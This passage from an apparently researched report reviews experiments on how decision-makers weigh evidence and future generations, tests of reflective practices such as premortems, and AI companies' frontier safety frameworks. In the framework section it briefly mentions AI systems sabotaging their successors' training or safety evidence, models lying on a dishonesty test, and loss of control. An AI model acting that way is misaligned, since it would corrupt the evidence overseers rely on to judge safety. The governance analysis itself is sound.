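Here k is the weight the person gives to the new evidence. Someone who expected a rise of 2 percentage points, saw a study reporting 4 and moved to 3 has a k of 0.5. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, gives the correct weight:

k = variance of the old belief ÷ (variance of the old belief + variance of the study)

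Variance measures uncertainty, so a person should move further when she was unsure to begin with or when the study is precise.

Participants gave more weight to good news than to bad news. In one of the main analyses, k was 0.17 higher when the studies' results were better than participants expected. When Vivalt and Coville kept only the answers with a k between 0 and 1, the difference fell to 0.08 and could have been due to chance. Participants also paid too little attention to how precise the studies were, but this result was clear in only one of three analyses. The researchers calculate that the two errors together could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10% too large and a range of likely results 31% too narrow.

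Policymakers began with higher and more confident estimates than researchers, although they said they knew less about the programmes. Their guesses resembled the results of 36 real studies of similar programmes, which found an average rise of 4.4 percentage points, so their optimism was not necessarily a mistake. The experiment found no clear difference in how the two groups responded to good news or precision, but with only about 80 policymakers it could have missed a modest one.

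Other experiments cast doubt on the good-news result. *Belief updating*, a discussion paper from the German research centre WZB, reports no such asymmetry in financial decisions. Neglecting precision may be the more important problem for a new technology, since early evidence about its effects usually comes from small or indirect tests. An executive who ignores precision would be as reassured by a brief safety test as by a long one. Vivalt and Coville also found an easy partial remedy, which is to show how many people a study included. People took precision into account more when they saw that number than when they saw the equivalent margin of error.

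### Brazilian mayors and a cheap policy

Changing a leader's estimate is useful only if it can change her decision. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) tested whether they could change both the estimates and the decisions of local leaders in Brazil, where mayors have considerable power over schools, health and local taxes.

In the first of two experiments by Hjort and colleagues, 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, guessed how much a programme for young children would improve test scores. They could then learn the result of a real study by giving up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Those who saw a result moved their estimates towards it, and moved further when the study was large. But they seemed to respond less to sample size than Bayes' rule implies, and about a quarter did not change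 their estimate at all. There was little sign that good news influenced them more than bad, though the test was not very precise.

The second experiment measured what governments did. At a convention for mayors in 2016, the researchers randomly chose 881 of 1,818 municipalities and invited their mayors to a 45-minute talk about studies showing that reminder letters persuade more people to pay their taxes. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked local officials whether their municipality was sending such letters.

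Among municipalities whose mayors were not invited to the talk, 32% sent the letters. Attending the talk raised the probability of sending them by 10 percentage points, but only 38% of invited mayors attended, so the invitation itself raised adoption by roughly 4 points. Mayors who could not run again were about as likely as the others to attend and to adopt the letters, which suggests that the prospect of re-election was not the main reason for acting on the research.

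This experiment is rare evidence that a better estimate can change a government's decision. But reminder letters are an almost ideal case, because they cost little, bring in money quickly and harm no powerful group. Some mayors may also have acted because the talk reminded them of unpaid taxes, or because a respected organisation seemed to recommend the letters. The experiment does not show whether mayors would respond the same way to research that supports spending a large sum now to benefit people in 2060.

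### Leaving something for the next group

None of the experiments so far required anyone to give up money for people who come later. Hauser, Rand and colleagues, in *Cooperating with the future* (2014), designed the Intergenerational Goods Game to study that choice. It works as follows:

1. Five players form a "generation" and share a pool of 100 units.
2. Each player takes between 0 and 20 units and keeps them as earnings.
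3. If the five take 50 units or fewer in total, the pool refills to 100 for the next group. If they take more than 50, the pool stays empty and every later group earns nothing.
4. After each generation there is an 80% chance that another will follow, so a game lasts five generations on average.

Later players cannot reward or punish earlier ones, so a group that cares only about its own earnings should take all 100 units. A group that wants to preserve the pool can take an average of 10 units per member.

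When players chose individually, 68% took 10 units or fewer, but the pools still ran out quickly. Of the 18 games that continued to a second generation, only four still had a full pool. By the third generation two pools were left, and by the fourth there were none.

A minority could do so much damage because one player taking too much can be enough to destroy the pool. If four players take 10 units and one takes 20, the total is 60 and the pool is gone. If each player has a 68% chance of taking 10 and otherwise takes 20, all five will take 10 only about 15% of the time. A player can occasionally compensate for another's excess by taking less than her share, but the pool has to survive every generation.

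In another version of the game, each of the five players voted for an amount and everyone received the median, or middle, vote. All 20 pools then survived every generation. Three restrained players can overrule two greedy ones under this rule, so if 68% of players vote for restraint, a restrained majority forms about 81% of the time. Voting also reassured people who were willing to hold back but did not want to do so alone, and the restrained share rose to 88%. At that level, a restrained majority forms almost 99% of the time.

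Most of the benefit of voting disappeared when three of the five players had to follow a vote among themselves and the other two could take what they liked. Hauser and colleagues simulated long games by repeatedly drawing on the players' real choices, and found that 84% of the pools survived 15 generations when the vote bound everyone, compared with 1.5% when it bound only three players. Voting worked less well when groups had to take less to preserve the pool. Each 10-unit cut in the amount a group could safely take lowered a pool's chance of surviving by about 15 percentage points.

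According to Evonomics, the players were workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They had no experience of office and little money at stake. Voting protected later groups only because most current players already wanted to protect them. A selfish majority would have voted to empty the pool.

The game nevertheless helps to explain why voluntary restraint among AI companies may be fragile even if most of their leaders are sincere. An agreement that three of five companies follow resembles the failed partial vote, although a company that refused to join would still have to answer to courts and customers. The comparison is weaker when it comes to what is safe, because every player knew that the limit was 50 units, whereas AI companies disagree about where the danger begins, and a company that sees no danger has no reason to support a limit.

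### Whether power narrows a leader's view

A popular explanation for short-sighted leadership is that power makes people worse at seeing things from other people's point of view. In a 2006 experiment, Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked some participants to write about a time when they had power over someone, and others about a time when someone had power over them. Everyone then drew a letter E on their forehead. Those who had recalled having power were more likely to draw it the right way round for themselves, so that it looked backwards to anyone facing them.

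Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated the experiment in person and with online participants in the United States and Britain. Only the American online group leaned in the predicted direction. Across all the groups the odds ratio was 0.85, where 1 means power made no difference. The margin of error ran from 0.55 to 1.33, so the result is compatible with no effect or a moderate one in either direction, and it does not prove the original finding wrong. They presented the work as a conference poster, which gives few details.

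A related claim about power has held up less well. A study of 42 people reported that standing in a dominant posture changed people's hormones and made them take more risks. When Ranehill and colleagues (2015) tried a similar procedure with 200 people, those in dominant postures felt more powerful, but their hormone levels and willingness to gamble did not change, as The Psychologist reports.

Even if remembering an occasion of power for a few minutes reliably made people worse at picturing a letter from the other side, the finding would be hard to apply to a chief executive. Running a company for ten years is a very different experience, and imagining someone's life in 2060 takes a different skill. Experiments with real executives have had more encouraging results. Ernst Fehr and John List (2004) had chief executives in Costa Rica play a game in which one person sends money to another, the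 experimenters increase the amount, and the receiver decides how much to return. The chief executives were more trusting and more trustworthy than students who played the same game. But the receiver's choice affected someone in the same session, who is much easier to keep in mind than someone not yet born.

### From these tasks to a technology without precedent

These experiments gave people information that a decision-maker facing a new technology would not have. The politicians read exact probabilities and guaranteed sums, and none considered a delay longer than two years. The officials in Vivalt and Coville's experiment knew that the new studies repeated an earlier one, and the Brazilian mayors heard about a policy that other governments had already tried. A leader deciding whether to release an unusually capable AI model may have no earlier case to compare it with, and her advisers may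 disagree about which effects are possible.

Some of the errors would probably be worse in that situation. If officials pay too little attention to a margin of error printed in front of them, they are unlikely to do better when nobody can calculate one. Other results may not apply, because people might take much more care over a choice that could kill someone than over an imaginary loan programme, and a real leader has weeks to think and a staff to challenge her.

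None of the people in these experiments ran an AI company, and an ordinary experiment on those who do would be difficult. A researcher would need about 160 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the 13-point gap on the loan programme, and the frontier AI companies have only a handful of chief executives between them. A more practical test would use the many smaller decisions managers in these companies make. A company could choose at random whether a safety report begins with the number of tests behind its estimate, and record how often managers ask for more testing before they approve the next step.

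## Trials of structured reflection

Politicians and officials make many of the same errors as everyone else, so researchers and companies have tried to change how people decide instead of who decides. A reflective practice is a planned exercise in which decision-makers examine their assumptions and the possible effects of a choice before making it. Some take less than an hour and others last months. The evidence that they work is thin, and much of it comes from the people who designed them.

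### The premortem

In a premortem, a team assumes that its plan has already failed and works out why. The psychologist Gary Klein, in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), brought the method to a business audience. Collins, in *The premortem*, sets out the steps:

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the plan has failed spectacularly.
3. Each person writes down, alone, every reason they can think of, including those they would normally keep quiet about.
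4. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason at a time until the list is complete.
5. The manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

The exercise makes it safer to criticise, because everyone has been told to. In one of Klein's examples, a previously silent member of a military software project pointed out that its algorithms would run badly on laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut they had been reluctant to mention.

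Collins explains that in a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". His figure comes from this study, but the study did not assess the quality of the reasons, so it does not support the word "correctly".

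Later experiments tested the whole method. Collins describes one by Beth Veinott and colleagues (2010), in which 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or only its cons. Their confidence rose again after they suggested solutions. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) also found a drop in confidence among 53 students, while people who imagined success did not differ from a control group. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with. Neither experiment could show whether they were, because nobody carried out the plans.

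Two studies came closer to measuring better planning. Gallop and Bischoff (2016), also described by Collins, gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a new fuse to a torpedo. Faculty scorers judged that premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible than brainstorming teams did. The premortem teams were also better at spotting serious risks that the planners of the real project had missed. Each team had four to six people, so there were at most 25 teams. In a 2017 master's thesis, *Improving Planning*, army cadets made fewer fouls in field exercises when they used a premortem instead of the standard military method, and they took no longer. The thesis also compared premortems with simply imagining the worst case. One experiment found no difference in the number of reasons given, and another favoured the premortem.

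The largest set of experiments is less encouraging. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports three studies and a pilot in which 2,345 people predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems reduced overconfidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people blamed more of their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and were no more likely to act to improve their results. They worked alone on personal goals, so a project team with a manager ready to revise the plan might behave differently.

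### A premortem on a model release

Suppose a frontier AI company plans to release a model that can operate a customer's software for days with little supervision. Six weeks before the launch, the executive who will approve it meets the release manager, two engineers, the head of safety and someone from customer support. She asks them to imagine that it is 2031 and the release was a disaster, and to list the causes. If she had chosen a date a month after launch, they would probably list crashes and bad headlines.

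Everyone writes alone for ten minutes. Each person must include at least one mistake the company itself made, because people tend to blame bad luck or outsiders. The table shows three of the participants' reasons.

| Why the release failed | Early sign | Change to the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Customers gave the model more authority than the company had tested | Permissions that customers grant in the first month | Limit permissions by default |
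| One faulty update stopped payments at hundreds of firms on the same day | Identical errors at several customers | Send updates to a few customers first |
| Firms stopped training junior staff, and by 2031 few people could check the model's work | Customers cutting human review | Pay for a yearly outside study; no quick remedy |

The team now has to estimate the risks, a step the basic method leaves out. For example, it might put the chance of the payments failure at 5% and the damage at $2 billion. Sending updates out in stages would halve the chance and cost $20 million. The expected saving is $50 million, worth about $36 million today if the damage comes in five years and the discount rate is 7%. Staging the updates is therefore worthwhile unless the original chance is below about 3%. The numbers are guesses, but colleagues can dispute a guess of 5% more easily than a feeling that things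 will be fine.

The executive then runs the exercise in reverse, imagining that it is 2031 again and everyone regrets that the company held the model back for a year. Perhaps hospitals that would have used it to clear their waiting lists had nothing else as good. In this second round, the executive considers the benefits lost through delay.

Finally, the executive signs a record of both lists and a rule for stopping. For example, the launch is delayed if customers in a small trial give the model untested permissions in more than one case in a hundred. The third reason in the table is still the hardest to act on, because nobody in the room represents people who will start work in 2031, and a launch team can do little for them in six weeks.

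### Speaking for future generations

In Future Design, a method developed by the Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo, ordinary participants represent future generations for a single discussion. Some governments instead appoint a permanent commissioner to represent them.

Yoshio Kamijo, Saijo and colleagues (2017) tested the idea in a laboratory game. Each group of three players represented a generation and chose between two sums of money to divide among themselves, roughly $36 or $27. If they took the larger sum, both options shrank by $9 for the next group. In some groups, one player was told to speak for future generations. In those groups, 60% of participants chose the smaller, sustainable sum, compared with 28% in the other groups.

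The representative had only one voice in three and could not block a decision, so much of the effect must have come from persuasion. But a player told to defend the future may also have guessed what the experimenters hoped to see, and restraint cost each person only about $3. People's baseline willingness to leave money for the next group also varies between places. When Shibly Shahrier, Koji Kotani and Saijo ran the basic game in Bangladesh, people in the capital, Dhaka, were much less willing to do so than villagers.

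The best-known municipal trial took place in 2015 in Yahaba, a town in northern Japan. Keishiro Hara and colleagues (2019) describe how some groups of residents planned for 2060 from their present point of view, while others imagined that they were already living in 2060. Both kinds of group then negotiated a shared list of measures. More than half of the measures on the list came from the groups that had imagined living in 2060.

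That result shows influence on a list of proposals, but the town government still decided what to do with them. In 2018 the mayor declared Yahaba a "Future Design town", and officials later used the method in the town's general plan. Supporters also credit the method with residents' acceptance of higher water charges to pay for replacing old pipes. But Yahaba had been discussing its water system with residents for years, and there was no comparable town without the workshops to measure it against.

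### A social scientist in the laboratory

Future Design asks people to step outside their own time for an afternoon. Socio-Technical Integration Research, led by Erik Fisher of Arizona State University, instead puts a social scientist or philosopher in a laboratory for about 12 weeks to question researchers while they work. The visitor and a researcher return regularly to a decision the researcher is facing and discuss four things:

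- **Opportunity:** what is there to decide?
- **Considerations:** what matters to the choice, including effects on society?
- **Alternatives:** what else could the researcher do?
- **Outcomes:** what might follow from each option?

A chemist about to order a toxic solvent might explain to a visitor that the laboratory has always used it. The visitor asks what else would work and where the waste goes. A week later they discuss what the chemist did. The visitor doesn't tell her what to choose, and she has the authority to change her own experiment immediately.

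Fisher first tried this approach in an engineering laboratory in Colorado. From 2009 his project sent doctoral students to about 20 laboratories in North America, Europe and Asia. Each student usually compared two laboratories, questioning researchers closely in one and mainly observing in the other. The students documented changes to materials, safety routines and waste disposal, and sometimes to the design of experiments or the research questions.

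These are real changes to technical work, and few other methods have evidence of any. However, the person who asked the questions also recorded the results, and laboratories that agree to host a philosopher are probably more open to change than most. Most of the changes were small and local, since a bench scientist can replace a solvent but can't decide whether her field should exist or who will own its products.

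### Workshops and tools for AI developers

Google has adapted this kind of reflection to software teams. Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2023), in *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination*, describe a series of workshops, which facilitators usually hold while a team is still developing its idea. They run in four stages:

1. **Reflection.** The team states the values behind its work and describes a world in which its technology has succeeded and is everywhere.
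2. **Expansion.** Facilitators present a story, written for that team, which carries the technology 5 or 10 years forward and ends on a cliffhanger. Participants play different roles and argue against one another. They also look for harms and for people the team has overlooked.
3. **Evaluation.** The team uses several moral theories to work through conflicts between its values.
4. **Action.** The team writes "responsibility objectives" that can go into its product requirements or performance goals.

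*Moral Imagination for Engineering Teams* (Keeling, Lange and colleagues, 2024) calls the story in the second stage a technomoral scenario. Such a scenario makes engineers consider distant effects, which many company reviews never do. Lange and colleagues argue that review boards mostly get involved late in a product's development, and that ethics courses for individuals don't help them persuade their colleagues.

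Google had held more than 50 workshops by 2023 and more than 70 by 2025. Lange and colleagues say their paper does not evaluate whether the method works, and they don't claim that it is better than formal review. The method seems sensibly designed, but the number of workshops only measures activity. It would be much more informative to compare teams' product plans before and after a workshop, and to compare those changes with the changes in similar teams that had no workshop.

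Software can prompt similar thinking at lower cost. *Farsight* (2024) tested a tool that shows developers possible harms while they build an application with AI. Participants listed harms from an email summariser on their own, used the tool or a written guide on a second application, and then listed harms from an article summariser without help. Those who had used the tool listed more harms than before, and many had begun to picture particular users and situations. The average likelihood and severity of the harms they listed did not change. They had become better at identifying effects, which is the first part of systematic weighing, but a manager would still have to judge which harms should stop a release.

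Researchers have continued to build such tools. *AI Mismatches* (2025) offers a way to look for harms in an idea for an AI product before anyone writes code. It argues that some ideas are flawed from the start and that later fixes can make matters worse. *RiskLens* (2026) describes other tools, including one that collects accounts of unwanted consequences from online articles and one that sorts possible uses by the risk categories of the EU's AI Act. They are all meant for designers, developers and researchers. No published trial appears to have tested any of these exercises with the chief executive or board of a frontier AI company.

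### Reflection as a condition of funding

Stanford University tied reflection to research funding, rather than relying on goodwill as a workshop does. American universities have review boards that protect the people who take part in experiments, but the boards don't normally consider harm to society. *ESR* (2021), by the computer scientist Michael Bernstein and colleagues, describes the Ethics and Society Review, which they created to consider such harm for a large AI funding programme at the university.

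Applicants write a short statement on the risks their project could pose to society and how they plan to reduce them. A panel from several disciplines reads it and can ask questions or request changes. The programme releases no money until the process is complete. The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year.

In surveys and interviews, 58% of the researchers said that the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to submit future projects to it. Researchers also asked for more help in thinking through social questions, which suggests that they did not see the statement as a formality. But the survey was small, covering 41 proposals, and the people who built the process also evaluated it. "Influenced" could mean anything from an extra paragraph to a new method, and researchers who had just received a grant had reason to view the panel favorably.

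Stanford uses its statement to ask applicants directly about harm, which corrects a weakness in ordinary grant applications. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that large public funders ask about impact in terms such as "public benefit" and "societal needs", so applicants have little incentive to mention harm.

### Reflection at publication

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, required every submitted paper to include a statement of its broader impact. The statement did not count towards the page limit. According to *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), official guidance was limited, though it included advice for theoretical work with no foreseeable effect on society. The organisers said they would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but statements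 may have helped reviewers decide which papers to flag for a separate ethics check.

The same study sorted 300 statements by the kinds of impact they discussed, such as privacy, jobs and the environment, and by how specific or uncertain they were. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) published and analysed all 1,898 statements. Both projects show what researchers were willing to write, but not whether writing it changed any of their experiments, most of which were finished by the time of submission.

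The conference replaced the separate statement with a checklist in 2021 that includes a question about whether the paper discusses possible negative effects on society. A checklist is easier to complete and enforce. It also lets authors answer in one word, although they are supposed to point to a discussion in the paper.

A more recent study, *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026), examined whether researchers changed work that reviewers had flagged as an ethical concern. It used submissions to ICLR, another leading AI conference, which makes its rejected papers and their reviews public. Of nearly 48,000 submissions, 2,498 had been flagged. The team traced 446 of these that were rejected or withdrawn and then appeared elsewhere, and compared the two versions of each.

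| What changed after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

In some of the 76 papers, researchers had added safety tests, removed details that could identify people, or restricted access to data. The research in the other papers did not change. Nishi and colleagues also read the full reviews of 25 papers and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. One author they interviewed called peer review "really about an editorial process".

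The 17% may understate the flags' influence. The study could not count authors who abandoned a project because of a flag, and it did not follow accepted papers, whose authors may have made changes while reviewers still had power over them. Some flags were probably unnecessary too, since in 6 of the 25 cases read closely, the researchers were already following the relevant practice. But some authors may have changed a method for reasons unrelated to ethics, and only three of the 25 invited to an interview agreed.

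### Who can change the decision, and when

| Method | Can the person reflecting change the decision? | When does reflection happen? |
|---|---|---|
| Premortem | The team can change its plan; cancelling it usually takes someone senior | After planning, before the work or launch begins |
| Future Design | Yes in the game; in a town, officials decide | Early, while plans are open |
| Socio-Technical Integration Research | Yes, for everyday laboratory choices | Throughout the work |
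| Moral imagination workshops | Yes for design; executives decide on larger matters | Usually early |
| Ethics and Society Review | Yes for the project's design; the panel can hold up the money | Before funding |
| NeurIPS statements | Yes in principle, but the work is largely finished | At submission |

The evidence of change is stronger for methods that reach people early, while they still control the work. This pattern is suggestive at best, because the studies measured different things. Stanford's 58% is based on what researchers said about their own projects, while ICLR's 17% is based on what outsiders could see in a revised paper, so the two figures can't be compared.

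The Collingridge dilemma limits early reflection, because a team knows least about its product's effects early in development. Repeating the exercise later partly addresses this. An AI company could hold one premortem before a training run, when it can still choose the data and the purpose of the model, and another before release, when it has test results. The person who approves each step would need to attend, along with her advisers.

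### Paperwork and ethical cover

One of the two main criticisms of these practices is that reflection becomes paperwork that people complete without changing anything. The ICLR study supports this criticism for reviews that come late and lose their effect when a paper is rejected. Nishi and colleagues propose two requirements that would add paperwork but be harder to ignore: authors would confidentially disclose earlier flags when they submit to a new conference, and an ethics check would take place before researchers collect their data.

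The criticism applies to some methods more than others. Fisher's laboratory visits led to visible changes in laboratory work, and Stanford's panel could withhold funding. Even a dull form can be useful if someone reads it and has the power to refuse approval, as it was under the American rules on recombinant DNA in the 1970s.

The second charge, that reflection provides ethical cover, is more serious because it means the exercise does harm. A company could hold a thoughtful workshop, release the product it had always intended to, and then cite the workshop to regulators. Or a team might take more risks because it feels it has done its ethical duty. None of these trials tested for either effect. Companies could answer part of the charge by publishing how many projects their exercises altered, delayed or stopped. Lange and colleagues report how many workshops Google held, but not how many products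 changed as a result.

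## What AI companies' rules and ownership structures require

A premortem or workshop can stop a release only if somebody with authority acts on the result. At a frontier AI company, the frontier safety framework names the people who approve a decision, and the charter and share structure determine who can appoint, overrule or dismiss them.

### One decision, from test to signature

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company names the people who must approve its riskiest decisions, so it is possible to follow one decision all the way through. Suppose that Anthropic has trained a model that might help someone develop a new biological weapon. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, the decision goes like this:

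1. **Test.** Staff examine whether the model crosses a threshold. It does if a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists in the world they would otherwise have to recruit. The weapon must also be capable of causing an event at least as bad as Covid-19.
2. **Safeguards.** If the model crosses the threshold, Anthropic applies protections at least as strong as its existing "ASL-3" set. These include automated filters on dangerous requests, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model.
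3. **Assessment.** Internal experts write a Risk Report on the danger that remains and on whether the benefits justify it. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the reasoning.
4. **Sign-off.** The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead.
5. **Notification.** They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake that elects part of the board.

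The board and the trust normally learn of the decision after the two executives have made it. They must approve the report only when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks. The trust can also demand an outside review. Anthropic has no written procedure for a disagreement between Amodei and the officer. If both must approve, the officer has a veto, though few employees would find it easy to overrule their chief executive.

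Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, each covering several models. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model that only staff use, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating AI research. Employees could therefore work with such a model for weeks before anyone outside the company knew about these risks.

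Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's leadership makes the equivalent decision, and the board can reverse it. At both companies, therefore, executives decide and directors can intervene if they learn of a problem in time.

### Which harms count

The table compares the harms for which five companies have set formal thresholds. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI describe the frameworks they published in 2025, and companies revise these documents often.

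| Company | Harms with formal thresholds | Closest it comes to a slow or delayed harm |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | Sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Manipulation, covered in its separate Frontier Governance Framework |
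| Google DeepMind | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research | Manipulation that changes people's beliefs on a large scale |
| Meta | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | None |
| xAI | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI | Loss of control |

None of the five companies tells its staff how many years ahead to look, but Anthropic has one threshold for a delayed effect. It covers the risk that an AI system used widely within the company could quietly interfere with the training of its successors, or with the evidence about their safety, and so make a disaster more likely much later. Anthropic requires its staff to report on this risk.

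Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no thresholds for slow effects on work and politics. A model could gradually eliminate the junior jobs in which people learn a profession, or weaken trust in elections over ten years, without crossing any of the policy's thresholds. Anthropic says it wants to keep the scaling policy focused on catastrophes, and it leaves such questions to its usage policy and its research on social effects. This division is reasonable, because a government has a better claim than a company to decide what should happen to the labour market. But neither the usage policy nor the research programme includes a rule that could delay a launch.

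Anthropic comes closer to dealing with the concentration of power. One of its thresholds covers AI that could automate research fast enough to upset the global balance of power. Once AI reaches that threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers use controls strong enough to stop any employee from misusing an unrestricted model, "up to and including the company's CEO". It makes this recommendation to the whole industry and does not promise to follow it alone. Anthropic itself plans to keep records of all critical AI development and search them for worrying behaviour by insiders.

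A threshold is more useful to outsiders if they can check whether a model meets it. In its 2025 framework, xAI said it would deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than one in 20 forbidden questions about subjects such as weapons, and was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Anyone with access to the model could check these figures. But the MASK limit is lax as well as precise, since a model could lie in 49% of cases and still meet it.

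### How assessors scored the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and backed each of the 780 scores with quotations and reasons. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

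A company that copied the best commitment any of the 12 companies had made on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median score.

| Area | Median | If a company copied the best of its peers |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |

AI companies should be most embarrassed by their governance scores. Their low scores for analysis partly reflect immature science, since nobody yet knows how to estimate some of the risks of AI. Appointing a senior risk officer requires no scientific progress, and banks have done it for decades, but the median score for having one was 0%. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, and only three other companies mentioned anything similar. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit.

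Two of the weakest areas directly concern long-term consequences. Most companies scored close to zero on finding risks that nobody has listed yet, which are likely to include the distant effects of a new technology. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues found that the companies used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Many also avoided committing to a pause by saying that they "may consider" one.

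These scores have limits. The researchers work or worked at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies, and their standard comes from an earlier framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the assessment. They acknowledge that scoring involved judgment and that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company that tested carefully but put little in writing would score badly. Anthropic rewrote its policy two months after the assessment, so its score of 34% is for rules that no longer apply.

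California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, according to Stelling and colleagues, though it's unclear what counts as a violation. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, which is about $1 million every 11 minutes. The fine may influence how companies write their frameworks more than how they behave, because a lawyer who wants to avoid violations will prefer "may consider pausing" to "will pause".

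### Anthropic's retreat from an unconditional pause

The first frameworks contained firmer language. In its original 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. All three early policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* included conditions for halting development.

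Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In the biological weapon example, it promises to maintain its existing type of protection and extend it to more uses. Its more demanding recommendation for the industry is that developers should be able to argue convincingly that even well-funded attackers would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require security that could resist most operations by leading state hackers.

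Whether Anthropic must delay a model now depends on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead in developing a "highly capable" model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can show strong safety measures | To match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
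| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| Competitors are close behind or ahead, and at least one is careless | No specific promise to delay |

The last situation looks most likely, since several companies are competing closely and disagree about safety. Anthropic added in April that it would "strongly consider pausing" in situations its commitments do not cover, but considering a pause is a weak obligation.

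The promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which have crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably helped to double the pace of progress. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year, and use it three times as efficiently, they make a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would mean making two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain. A model could become very dangerous in other ways long before it crosses the threshold.

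Anthropic also changed this threshold in April and July. Under the July version, a model does not cross it if AI tools dramatically speed up research but other obstacles keep the overall pace unchanged. This reasoning is sound if the threshold is meant to catch runaway progress. However, Anthropic has to obey the rule and is also redefining it as its models improve. It publishes a log of the changes with its reasons, so outsiders can at least see what has happened.

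Anthropic's defence of version 3.0 resembles the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. If one careful developer stops while the others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The public cares about the total risk from all companies, and one company's pause might not reduce it.

The news site Transformer called the change "The end of voluntary pauses". Chris Painter of METR told Time magazine he worried that, without clear tripwires, danger could increase gradually with no single moment that raised the alarm. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that companies which measure their own risk against their rivals' could all lower their standards together. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar clause, under which the company may relax its requirements if another developer releases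 a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI says so publicly and the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk. With both clauses in place, one company's carelessness can allow two others to relax their requirements at the same time.

Anthropic is probably right that it could not have kept the old promise for long without sacrificing too much. A promise that a company would abandon under pressure offers little protection, and Anthropic is more honest about this in the new policy. The revision also requires Anthropic to publish more of its reasoning, including what it knows about competitors' safeguards when it relies on a comparison with them. But under the old rule, outsiders only had to ask whether the safeguards were ready. Now they must also know how far ahead Anthropic is and how careful everyone else is, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack that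 information itself.

### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

OpenAI's September 2026 proposal would apply safety cases to frontier reinforcement learning runs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the safety case, as a form of argument, to safety-critical industries.

Requiring a safety case reverses the usual burden of proof. Under a capability threshold, a company keeps working until a test reveals a danger, so a poor test lets a dangerous model through. If the company must make a safety case instead, a poor test leaves a gap in the argument, and work should stop until someone fills it.

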